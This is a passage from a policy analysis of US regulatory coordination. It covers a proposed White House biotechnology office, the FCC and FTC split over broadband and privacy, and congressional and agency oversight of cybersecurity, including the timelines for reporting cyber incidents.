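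In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that Congress created, proposed a stronger version, a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Members of both parties introduced a bill that month to create the office. According to NSCEB's summary, *National Biotechnology Initiative Act 2025* (2025), the bill would have the office publish a national strategy every five years, and the wider initiative would cost $132 million over five years. Buchman and Kovak would also have the office run a single website where a developer could describe a product, receive one list of every agency's requirements and submit one set of documents.

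The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the office's powers in detail. Representative Stephanie Bice offered this version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. For each type of product, the office would negotiate an interagency agreement that lists the deadlines, the data required and the points at which one agency hands over to another. If the agencies could not agree in time, the director of the White House budget office would identify the gaps and overlaps, negotiate an agreement and oversee any changes to the rules.

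The office would be a coordinator, like the committee of 1985, but it would have a statute behind it and a senior official to take over when talks failed. That official would still have to negotiate, because the procedure would not let the budget director excuse EPA from a duty that Congress had given it, or extend the Department of Agriculture's authority to a plant that its statute does not cover.

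The office would also have two aims that may conflict. It would help companies bring products to market while coordinating the agencies that judge whether those products are safe, and under the text it would have to ease the burden on products that regulators understand well. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar but more serious conflict because it issued the licences itself. Under this proposal the agencies would still do the licensing, but companies that thought a review was taking too long would have an ally in the White House.

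The proposal made little progress in 2026. According to BioCentury's *House committee to vote on China investment and in-licensing restrictions* (2026), Bice's amendment was one of more than 1,100 that members submitted to the House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments that the House may debate. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the amendments for the floor debate, does not include it, and the House passed the defence bill without it in July. The Senate's version of the bill stalled. The House Appropriations Committee took a smaller step in reports on the 2027 spending bills, which NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* collects. It directed the White House science office to report on the resources such an initiative would need, and the budget office to report on regulatory gaps and overlaps.

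The idea still has support. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission and sponsored the Senate bill, was still calling for a biotechnology leader in the White House in September (Maddox 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). In November, the industry's trade association asked for a White House Office of Biotechnology (Bergeson 2026, *BIO Releases Plan to Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology Leadership*).

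The commission has had more success elsewhere. NSCEB counts 21 provisions that have become law. The defence law for 2026 also directed the Defense Department to create a biotechnology office, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. An office inside one department falls within the normal business of the committees that write the defence bill. The White House office would coordinate eight departments and agencies that answer to many different committees, which may be one reason it has been harder to pass. The commission's authority expires on 31 December 2026 (NSCEB 2026), and the bill will lapse with the current Congress a few days later unless both chambers pass it.

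## The internet: two regulators and no general privacy law

A decade after telling agencies to apply their existing laws to biotechnology products, the White House told them to mostly leave the internet alone. Two commissions shared the remaining oversight. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive conduct by businesses in general. Authority over broadband companies moved back and forth between them, and a court case threatened to leave some companies with no effective regulator. Congress passed separate privacy laws for health, finance and children, but never a general one.

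### Light regulation in the 1990s

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 rewrote American communications law just before most households went online. It kept the older law's separate parts for telephone companies, broadcasters and cable television, and it defined two mutually exclusive kinds of service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). A telecommunications service carries customers' messages unchanged, as a telephone line does. The FCC heavily regulates companies that sell this service as common carriers, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications line, and the FCC has little power over it.

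In 1996 the distinction was easy to apply. Most people dialled up, so the telephone company sold the line and a firm such as America Online sold the email and web access. With broadband, a cable company sold the connection and services such as email in one subscription, which the statute did not clearly put in either category.

In July 1997 a White House group led by Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Clinton, published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which 18 agencies had worked on. The White House argued that the internet would grow best in a market, "not in an environment that operates as a regulated industry." In a directive to agency heads (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997), Clinton told them to let the private sector lead and encourage it to regulate itself. Simon (1998), in *Present at the Creation*, calls this "an extraordinary turnabout",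 because in December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore had wanted the government to build the fastest networks and hand them to industry later.

The Clinton White House also named lead agencies for the work that remained. Magaziner described the policy as a commitment by government not to act. Such a policy was unusually easy to coordinate because no agency needed new powers or had to give way to another.

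### A railway exemption and broadband

The FTC's founding law of 1914 lets it act against almost any business except banks, "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce" and a few others. The common carriers of 1914 were mainly railways and telephone companies, and Congress exempted them to avoid a conflict with the agency that already regulated them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, traces this history in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018). In 1934 Congress moved the telephone companies to the new FCC, and in 1938 it adjusted the exemption to match.

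The FTC's power over broadband therefore depended on how the FCC classified it. If the FCC called broadband a telecommunications service, companies became common carriers when they sold it, and the FTC lost its authority over that business until the FCC reclassified broadband as an information service.

The FCC changed the classification because of a dispute over net neutrality, not to gain or give up jurisdiction. Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should not block lawful content or discriminate against it. A federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that the FCC could not impose net neutrality rules unless it treated broadband as a telecommunications service. The FCC's Democratic majorities wanted such rules and its Republican majorities did not, so the classification changed after the presidency passed from one party to the other.

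| Period | FCC's classification of broadband | Agency with main authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to June 2015 | Information service | FTC |
| June 2015 to June 2018 | Telecommunications service | FCC |
| Since June 2018 | Information service | FTC |

In April 2024 the FCC voted to switch again, but a court stopped that change before it took effect.

### The AT&T case and the gaps

AT&T had sold its early iPhone customers a plan with "unlimited" data. From 2011 it substantially slowed their connections once they had used a set amount of data in a billing cycle, whether or not the network was busy. In October 2014 the FTC sued the company for unfair and deceptive conduct. AT&T replied that as a telephone company it was a common carrier, so the exemption covered everything it did, including mobile data, which was not then a common-carrier service.

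On 29 August 2016 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that, in the nine western states, a company that sold telephone service was beyond the FTC's reach in all its businesses. The FCC could not take over, because its power over carriers covers only communications services, and by then telephone companies also ran websites, produced entertainment and sold home security. According to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*, both agencies agreed that the ruling created a potential gap. The ruling was precedent until 9 May 2017, when the Ninth Circuit's order in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2017) granted a rehearing before more judges and barred courts in the circuit from citing it.

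The FCC had authority over broadband customers' privacy but lost its rules. In October 2016 it adopted rules requiring broadband companies to get customers' permission before sharing sensitive data such as browsing history. Congress repealed the rules before the main ones took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal on 3 April 2017. The procedure Congress used bars the FCC from issuing substantially similar rules without a new law. Supporters of the repeal wanted the FTC to hold broadband companies and websites to the same standard, but the FTC had no authority over broadband until June 2018. Between the repeal and then, customers relied mainly on a general duty that Congress had written in 1996 with telephone companies in mind.

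On 14 December 2017 the FCC voted to make broadband an information service again, while the rehearing of the AT&T case was still undecided. A victory for AT&T would have left the biggest broadband companies with no effective regulator. The FCC would have given up its authority, and the FTC could not have taken over, because most of these companies also sold telephone service. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the FTC on 26 February 2018, before the new classification took effect in June, so the companies were never left without a regulator.

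The eleven judges held that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier activities. Courts in 1914 already treated a railway as a common carrier when it ran trains but not necessarily in its other businesses, and they knew that some carriers also operated amusement parks. The judges saw no harm in some overlap between the regulators, which they said was not unusual.

They also rejected AT&T's argument that the 2015 reclassification had ended the case. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that the FCC cannot seek refunds for customers and can punish only conduct from the past year, so the company would have escaped much of the penalty simply because its regulator had changed. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019. (Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not win refunds under the provision it had used, which narrowed the difference.)

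### Agreements that could not create authority

The two commissions tried to manage these changes with memoranda of understanding, one of the tools Freeman and Rossi describe. In November 2015 they wrote that they believed the FTC could still act on carriers' other businesses. Nine months later the panel ruled the opposite, and the agreement could not override that ruling.

The December 2017 agreement divided the work by task, according to TLP's *FCC & FTC Sign MOU on Internet Freedom Order* (2017). Broadband companies had to publish how they managed traffic, including whether they blocked or slowed any of it. The FCC would act against companies that failed to do so, and the FTC against those that published false information or were otherwise unfair or deceptive. Officials would share complaints and discuss possible investigations at regular meetings. Neither agency's decisions would bind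 the other, and either could leave the agreement on thirty days' notice.

The division was sensible and reduced the risk of duplication. The FTC presented it as part of a return to the authority it had lost in 2015. But the plan depended on the Ninth Circuit reversing the panel's decision, because an agreement between two agencies cannot give either one new powers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees both agencies, noted this condition in a critical statement, *Pallone on Memorandum of Understanding Between FTC and FCC* (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2017).

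In April 2024 the FCC reclassified broadband and announced that it would again enforce rules against blocking and slowing traffic (FCC, 2024). It also signed a third agreement with the FTC, the *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet FCC-FTC Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which would end the 2017 agreement only when the FCC's order took effect. The order never took effect, because the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for four states around the Great Lakes and the Ohio valley, suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down on 2 January 2025 (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025, *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules*).

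Earlier courts had let the FCC change how it classified broadband, under a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the 1996 definitions itself. It decided that broadband is an information service because broadband companies offer customers a "capability" to reach and use information. The judges wrote that this would "end the FCC's vacillations."

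The ruling made it clearer which agency is responsible but left federal regulators with less power over how companies treat traffic. The FTC can punish a broadband company that lies about slowing its rivals' traffic, but it has no general rule against doing so openly. *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, calls the ruling a significant blow to consumer privacy. States such as California and Washington have their own net neutrality laws, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC probably could not displace them, because appeals courts have held that the agency cannot override state rules where it has no authority itself.

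The instability came from an old exemption and a political dispute over net neutrality, not from a fight over jurisdiction between the commissions. Both argued for the same reading of the exemption in court, and the same committee in each chamber oversees them. Only Congress could settle the net neutrality dispute. Between 2019 and 2022 members introduced bills on both sides, and none became law.

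### One privacy law for each subject

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026), "no single law provides a framework" for data privacy in the United States. Most federal privacy laws began with a narrower concern. In 1987 a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and the next year Congress protected video rental records. The health privacy rules grew out of a 1996 law meant largely to help people keep their insurance when they changed jobs. Congress missed its own three-year deadline to write a health privacy law, which left the health department to write the rules. A 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, insurers and securities firms combine, and its privacy provisions govern how they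 share customers' information.

These laws developed much as King's theory would predict. Members of Congress added privacy rules to subjects that a committee already oversaw, and the same committee handled later amendments. As a result, protection depends on who holds the data. Federal health rules protect a heart rate that a hospital records, but usually not the same reading from a fitness app.

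Even within finance, four agencies write the rule on privacy notices and information sharing, and most financial regulators enforce it on the firms they supervise. Sometimes one agency writes a rule for a company and another enforces it.

Customers of most other companies depend on the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and on the states. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. By June 2026, 22 states had such laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

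### The bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

Congress has come closest to a general privacy law with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill. It would have limited companies to collecting only the data they needed and let people see and delete what companies held on them. The bill compromised on two old disputes, over preemption (federal law displacing state law on the same subject) and private lawsuits. It would have overridden most state privacy laws but spared some, and it would have let individuals sue companies, but only after a delay.

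On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, with both votes against coming from California Democrats. In September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's privacy law, and the full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak and did not take it up. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

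In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, agreed on a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes the bill's preemption as very broad. The bill also allowed private lawsuits, which many Republicans disliked. Some Democrats and civil rights groups turned against it when a new draft dropped provisions on discrimination. In June 2024 the House committee cancelled its vote minutes before members were due to meet, after Republican leaders made their opposition known.

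Republicans on the committee then wrote a bill by themselves. In April 2026 they introduced the SECURE Data Act for the general economy, while the Financial Services Committee introduced the GUARD Financial Data Act for financial firms. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills* calls the two bills part of a "unified House Republican effort". The SECURE Data Act would let people delete their data and refuse targeted advertising. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it.

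Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover both companies under the FTC Act and common carriers under the Communications Act. A future reclassification of broadband would therefore matter less, at least for privacy.

At a hearing in June 2026, Republicans and Democrats disagreed mainly over whether the bill should preempt state laws. Republicans said that a single standard would spare companies a patchwork of laws and protect people in states that had none. Pallone replied that the bill would stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. Members also disagreed on how to limit data collection. The bill would let companies collect what they needed for disclosed purposes, and Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC objected that companies would simply disclose more purposes in policies few people read.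 Two Republicans also had doubts. One thought companies should have to get people's permission before sharing their data, and the other questioned whether clicking "yes" on a long policy counts as real consent.

By September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the chance of a general privacy law by the end of the year at "vanishingly small", Quinlan reports. Democrats won both chambers in November, which upended Republican plans to preempt state privacy and AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The 2026 bills will lapse in January.

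A narrower bill, on children's privacy and safety online, got further. *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a deal that House members of both parties reached in June 2026, with changes meant to address Democratic concerns about state laws. The House passed the bill, but *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* (Law360) reports that key senators already opposed it as too weak on large technology companies.

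### How much the committees were to blame

Committee rivalry has stopped bills on personal data. In 2006 the House Energy and Commerce, Financial Services, and Judiciary committees each approved its own bill on what companies must do when thieves steal customers' data. House leaders never combined the bills, and there is still no general federal law on the subject.

Conflict between committees explains much less about why the general privacy bills failed to pass. In 2022 the House committee supported the bill almost unanimously, and in 2024 the chairs of the two main committees wrote the bill together. In 2026 the two House committees avoided a dispute over jurisdiction by dividing the subject between them, with the general bill exempting financial institutions and the data that finance law already covers (Free State Foundation, 2026). Each bill stalled anyway, so better cooperation between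 committees would probably not have been enough to pass one.

Compromise on preemption is hard. Many companies support a federal law mainly because they want relief from state laws. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) describes the finance bill as trading stronger consumer rights for a single set of national rules. But members of Congress from states with strong laws would be voting to weaken their own voters' protection unless the federal law was at least as strong. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further, as existing finance law does, but companies would still face many different laws.

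Private lawsuits raise a similar difficulty. Supporters say that the FTC and state attorneys general cannot pursue every violation, so rights that only officials can enforce will often go unenforced. Opponents fear large class actions over minor breaches, like the case Facebook paid $650 million to settle under an Illinois law that lets people sue over the use of their facial data.

Still, the committee system gave some members' objections more weight than others. Cantwell and other Democrats objected to the substance of the 2022 bill, but as chair of the Senate committee she could also keep it from advancing. The division between committees shaped the 2026 bills too. Many technology companies now handle payments or lend money, and such a company might have had to work out which of the two laws covered each piece of data.

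### Did light regulation help the internet grow?

Supporters of the 1997 approach have a plausible case. Starting a website, unlike building a nuclear reactor, required no licence, so entrepreneurs could try services that no official had foreseen. A single internet regulator in 1997 would have had to write rules for search engines and social networks before anyone knew what they would become. Supporters can also point out that many of the world's largest internet companies are American. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman who led the 2017 repeal, argued that targeted action against bad actors had protected an open internet for years before 2015, and that "heavy-handed regulations" were unnecessary.

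One reply is that the early internet depended on another kind of regulation. Telephone companies were common carriers and had to connect customers to whichever internet provider they dialled, so thousands of small providers could start without building their own lines. The Clinton White House acknowledged that government had also helped to finance the internet's initial development. Europe had a general privacy law from 1995, and internet use grew there as well, though the largest internet companies developed elsewhere. This comparison shows little about the effect of privacy law, because Europe and the United States also differed in many other ways, including the size of their home markets and the supply of investment.

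Critics also doubt the motives behind the technology industry's warnings that regulation would damage the economy. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, argues that both parties have long given way to these warnings and to the industry's money. Haven heads Data & Society, a research institute that favours stronger protections. The warnings could be right in some cases, but Congress has little evidence of how a general privacy law would affect American companies because it has never passed one.

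The case for light regulation also does not justify dividing it among several regulators, which can together impose more rules than a single one. Broadband companies spent a decade in lawsuits over which agency could regulate them, and much of the business support for a federal privacy law comes from companies that now have to follow different privacy laws in many states.

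## Cybersecurity: many committees, sector agencies and a national coordinator

The light regulation of the 1990s left most companies to decide how well to protect their computers. As banks, hospitals and power companies came to depend on the internet, an attack on any of them concerned the committee and agency that oversaw its industry, as well as the committees and agencies responsible for crime, defence and homeland security. Reformers have repeatedly asked Congress to put cybersecurity under fewer committees, but it has mostly declined. Instead, it has created an agency to help everyone with security and a White House official to coordinate the other agencies.

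### Eighty-eight committees and subcommittees

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 congressional committees and subcommittees that oversaw the new Department of Homeland Security. It urged Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight". Five years later, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the commission's members said that Congress and the executive branch had carried out 80 to 90 percent of their 41 recommendations, but not this one.

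Later counts were mostly higher. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported 92 committees and subcommittees, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 108, compared with 36 for the much larger Defense Department. In a statement to the House Rules Committee (2014), Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said that Department of Homeland Security staff had taken part in 289 hearings and 4,300 briefings during one two-year Congress.

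These totals are a better measure of the burden on officials than of the obstacles to a bill, because they include many panels that can call an official to testify but have little say over the department's laws. A cybersecurity bill has to get past far fewer than 88 committees, though still more than one.

Congress partly followed the commission's advice. The Senate added homeland security to the work of its Governmental Affairs Committee in 2004, and the House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in 2005. But older committees kept much of their jurisdiction. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee kept airport security and the Coast Guard, and the Judiciary Committee kept immigration. The House Transportation Committee kept the Coast Guard and disaster relief. This is what King would expect, since members rarely vote to shrink their own committees. Roll Call's *Oversight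 Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011) found that some on Capitol Hill still opposed consolidation.

They had reasons besides self-interest. The Coast Guard also inspects ships and rescues sailors, and a committee concerned mainly with terrorism might neglect that work. Similarly, in cybersecurity, people who understand hospitals are more likely to know what happens to patients when a hospital's computers stop.

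### The bill that failed in 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 began as an attempt to settle the committees' claims in advance. Several Senate committees had been working on separate bills, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, pushed them to agree on one. Its sponsors included the Democratic chairs of the Commerce and Intelligence Committees and the chair and senior Republican of the Homeland Security Committee. The first version would have let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for the owners of the most important infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

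Reid planned to take the bill directly to the full Senate. Senior Republicans on several other committees objected that their committees had held no hearings on the text and had no chance to amend it. John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also objected to making the Department of Homeland Security a regulator, and thought the bill made too little use of the National Security Agency, the military's electronic spying agency. In March these senators introduced a rival bill that encouraged companies to share information about attacks but imposed no security requirements on them.

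The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, opposed the requirements. In July the sponsors made them voluntary and offered some legal protection to companies that met them. The Chamber still objected, arguing that regulators would eventually make voluntary standards compulsory. On 2 August the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 needed, and most Republicans voted no. The party leaders had also failed to agree on which amendments to allow, including one to repeal the 2010 health care law. A second attempt on 14 November failed by 51 to 47.

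Competition over jurisdiction explains some of this. Republicans who might have negotiated in their own committees had no part in writing the bill, and the dispute over the Department of Homeland Security was about who should have authority. But the sponsors had already settled the claims of three important committees, and the later concessions were aimed at business. Opposition to regulation therefore seems to have mattered more than rivalry between committees.

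Business was less united than the Chamber suggested. After the August vote, Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wrote to the heads of the 500 largest American companies. About 300 companies replied, and the committee's staff reported that many supported a voluntary programme, though some feared it would become compulsory.

In February 2013 President Obama used an executive order to do part of what the Senate had refused to do. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary security framework with industry, and the institute published it a year later. The order could not give any agency new power to make companies follow the framework.

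### The 2015 law and its lapse

Congress returned to information sharing, the part of cybersecurity policy that companies liked. Companies feared that if they shared technical details of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, customers might sue them for breach of privacy or competitors might claim the exchange was an illegal agreement. A law could remove these risks without requiring companies to do anything.

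In April 2015 the House passed two bills within two days on companies sharing cybersecurity data with the government, one each from its Intelligence and Homeland Security Committees. The Senate passed its own Intelligence Committee's bill in October by 74 votes to 21. The texts differed on how far the Department of Homeland Security should be the main recipient of the data. This mattered to the committees and to privacy groups, which did not want the data to go first to the military. Negotiators merged the texts, made the department the main civilian recipient, and put the result in a spending bill of about 2,000 pages, which President Obama signed on 18 December 2015.

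The Chamber of Commerce supported this bill. The change in business support probably explains the different outcome better than committee structure does, because Congress had not reorganised its committees since 2012 and at least three of them still claimed the subject. Other explanations are that hackers had meanwhile stolen the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office, and that Republicans had won the Senate. The committees' rivalry still affected how the law passed, since party leaders had to put the final version together.

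The law expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. The bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it in November, until 30 January 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February, an appropriations act extended it retroactively to the end of September 2026, according to a law firm's note, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A third temporary measure moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes that measure.

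Most members of both parties who work on the subject want a long renewal of the information-sharing law, and so does the Trump administration. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee approved one unanimously. In the Senate, Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has blocked it. He wants to add an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials, CISA. The agency's past contacts with social media companies angered Paul.

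The information-sharing law shows how much one committee chair can do even when committees are not disputing jurisdiction. The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and now heads an alliance of companies that share data on attacks, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Roll Call suggested in October that lawmakers could negotiate an updated law if Democrats won the Senate, which they did in November.

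### The Solarium Commission and the defence bill

In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a national strategy against serious cyberattacks. Its members included two senators, two representatives, senior officials and outside experts. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, many with draft legislation.

One of the commission's recommendations was that each chamber create a select committee on cybersecurity with the power to write bills, modeled on the two intelligence committees. Neither chamber did. Each chamber sets up its committees through its own rules, so the chairs who would have lost jurisdiction had to agree, and the commission had little to offer them in return. The House and Senate had created the intelligence committees in the 1970s after investigators exposed serious abuses by the spy agencies. Cyberattacks had caused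 no comparable scandal about Congress's own oversight.

Congress did adopt about 25 other recommendations in the defence law for 2021, including those for a National Cyber Director and new powers for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. President Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

The annual defence bill is useful for passing cybersecurity measures because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. A separate cybersecurity bill needs floor time in both chambers, which leaders often won't give it. A provision in the defence bill needs no floor time of its own, and a member who dislikes it must decide whether to vote against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay. The commission was well placed to use this route because its members could give finished text to colleagues on the Armed Services Committees, which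 write the defence bill. Its chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, sat on those committees, and another member, Representative Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee there.

When a provision of the defence bill falls within another committee's jurisdiction, the negotiators normally ask that committee's leaders for consent. A chair can agree without holding a hearing or a vote, which saves months, but can also refuse. So the bill works best for measures that other committees don't object to strongly enough to fight.

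Several measures have failed that test. The House put a proposal for stricter oversight of the most critical infrastructure companies into its 2023 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after banks and other industries objected. In 2026 the House included a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in its defence bill, but the Senate's version left it out. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the renewal, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses "at machine speed" (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul's objections had kept a long renewal out of earlier defence bills.

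Sponsors keep trying to add cybersecurity measures to the annual defense bill, the NDAA, because the alternatives are worse. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another planned addition, which would write into law CISA's role in the public system for tracking software flaws. The drawback is that members vote on such measures with little debate, as part of a bill they must pass anyway.

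### A lead agency for each industry

The executive branch divides the work by industry. Presidential policy names 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, and assigns at least one lead agency to each. The Treasury leads for finance, the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the EPA for water. Congress wrote the lead agencies' duties into the 2021 defence law, which calls them sector risk management agencies. They assess risks, share warnings and help companies during an attack.

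An agency can lead a sector without having firm authority to regulate its security. In 2023 the EPA told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during their regular inspections, relying on its existing power over the safety of drinking water. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and associations of water utilities joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The next month, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. It is not known whether inspections would have prevented that attack. The case is still a gap in the sense used here, because the agency responsible for the sector had found a weakness and lacked firm authority to address it.

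Pipelines had a different gap, in that the authority to regulate existed but had not been used. The Transportation Security Administration, better known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security, but it had published only voluntary guidelines. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the east coast's fuel, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. Within three weeks of the attack, the agency issued its first compulsory rules for pipeline cybersecurity.

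The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps all the sectors. Congress created it in November 2018 by reorganising and renaming an office of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems, and since 2021 it can search their networks for intruders without first asking them. It can make internet providers identify the owner of a vulnerable system so that it can warn the owner. It has no general power to make private companies improve their security, and its orders do not cover military and intelligence networks.

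This weakness can be an advantage, because a company under attack may be more willing to call an agency that cannot fine it. But CISA needs enough staff to help. It lost many employees in 2025, and in September 2026 it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Daniel told Roll Call that companies were receiving fewer alerts from CISA.

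### The National Cyber Director

The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator from 2009, but the post existed only as long as presidents wanted it. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished it in May 2018. The Solarium Commission therefore wanted an office created by statute, with a Senate-confirmed director.

The National Cyber Director advises the president, leads work on the national cybersecurity strategy and reviews whether agencies' budgets match it. The statute limits the office to 75 staff. The director can tell the president that an agency is spending too little but cannot change its budget, issue rules for companies or order a regulator to revise its rules. When the first director, Chris Inglis, took office in July 2021, a senior official on the National Security Council already did much of the same work. Congress had made the coordinator's position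 permanent but could not stop a president from appointing another coordinator.

The director's hardest task is to make the government's cybersecurity rules consistent, which officials call harmonisation. Federal law and an April 2024 presidential memorandum give the director's office the lead, but it and the other agencies have made limited progress, according to *GAO*, HSToday's summary of work by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The 2023 national strategy called for harmonisation, but the GAO told Congress in 2024 that the White House had set no date for completing it. The March 2026 strategy again made harmonisation a priority.

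### The 2022 law on reporting attacks

Until 2022 no law required infrastructure companies in general to tell the federal government about a cyberattack. The 2015 law only protected companies that reported voluntarily, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* points out. Some industries had reporting rules, but nobody received enough reports to see that the same group was attacking hospitals one week and food companies the next.

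Negotiators left a reporting requirement out of the defence bill in December 2021 because they had not agreed on which companies it should cover. The Senate passed one separately in March 2022, and the Justice Department publicly objected that companies would have to report to CISA but not to the FBI. This was a turf fight, since both sides wanted compulsory reporting but disagreed on which agency should get the reports. Congress kept CISA as the recipient but required it to pass reports to other agencies within 24 hours. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, as part of a spending bill, on 15 March 2022.

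Under the Act, a covered company must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The deadlines take effect only after CISA finishes a rule defining who and what the law covers. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations.

Congress knew that it was adding to many existing requirements, and it told the Department of Homeland Security to lead a council of agencies that would examine them. In September 2023 the department published an inventory of 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in force, which 22 agencies administered. The council had reviewed 52 requirements, including proposed ones, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Officials recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident,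 a common deadline where practical, and a common form.

To reduce duplicate reporting, the Act exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement to share the reports. The Act also generally bars regulators from bringing a case against a company using information that came only from its report to CISA. This encourages companies to be frank, but it also gives regulators a reason to keep requiring their own reports.

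### One attack and its deadlines

Suppose a publicly traded bank owns a network of hospitals. American law keeps most banks out of such businesses, so the example is artificial, but it puts one company under the rules of two sectors. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, the staff find that criminals have locked the bank's and hospitals' computers and copied the records of 20,000 patients. The company now faces several reporting deadlines, each triggered by a different event.

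| What starts the clock | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m.: the staff reasonably believe that a serious incident has happened | CISA, once its rule takes effect | Thursday, 8 a.m. (72 hours) |
| Monday, noon: the bank decides that the attack has seriously disrupted its services | Its federal banking supervisor | Tuesday, midnight (36 hours) |
| Wednesday: the company decides that the attack would matter to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public | The following Tuesday (four business days) |
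| Friday, noon: the company pays a ransom | CISA, once its rule takes effect | Saturday, noon (24 hours) |
| Monday: the hospitals discover that patients' data has been taken | The patients, the health department and, in most cases, local news media | No later than 60 days |

Every state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. The deadlines and definitions vary, so a company with customers in 30 states has to check 30 laws.

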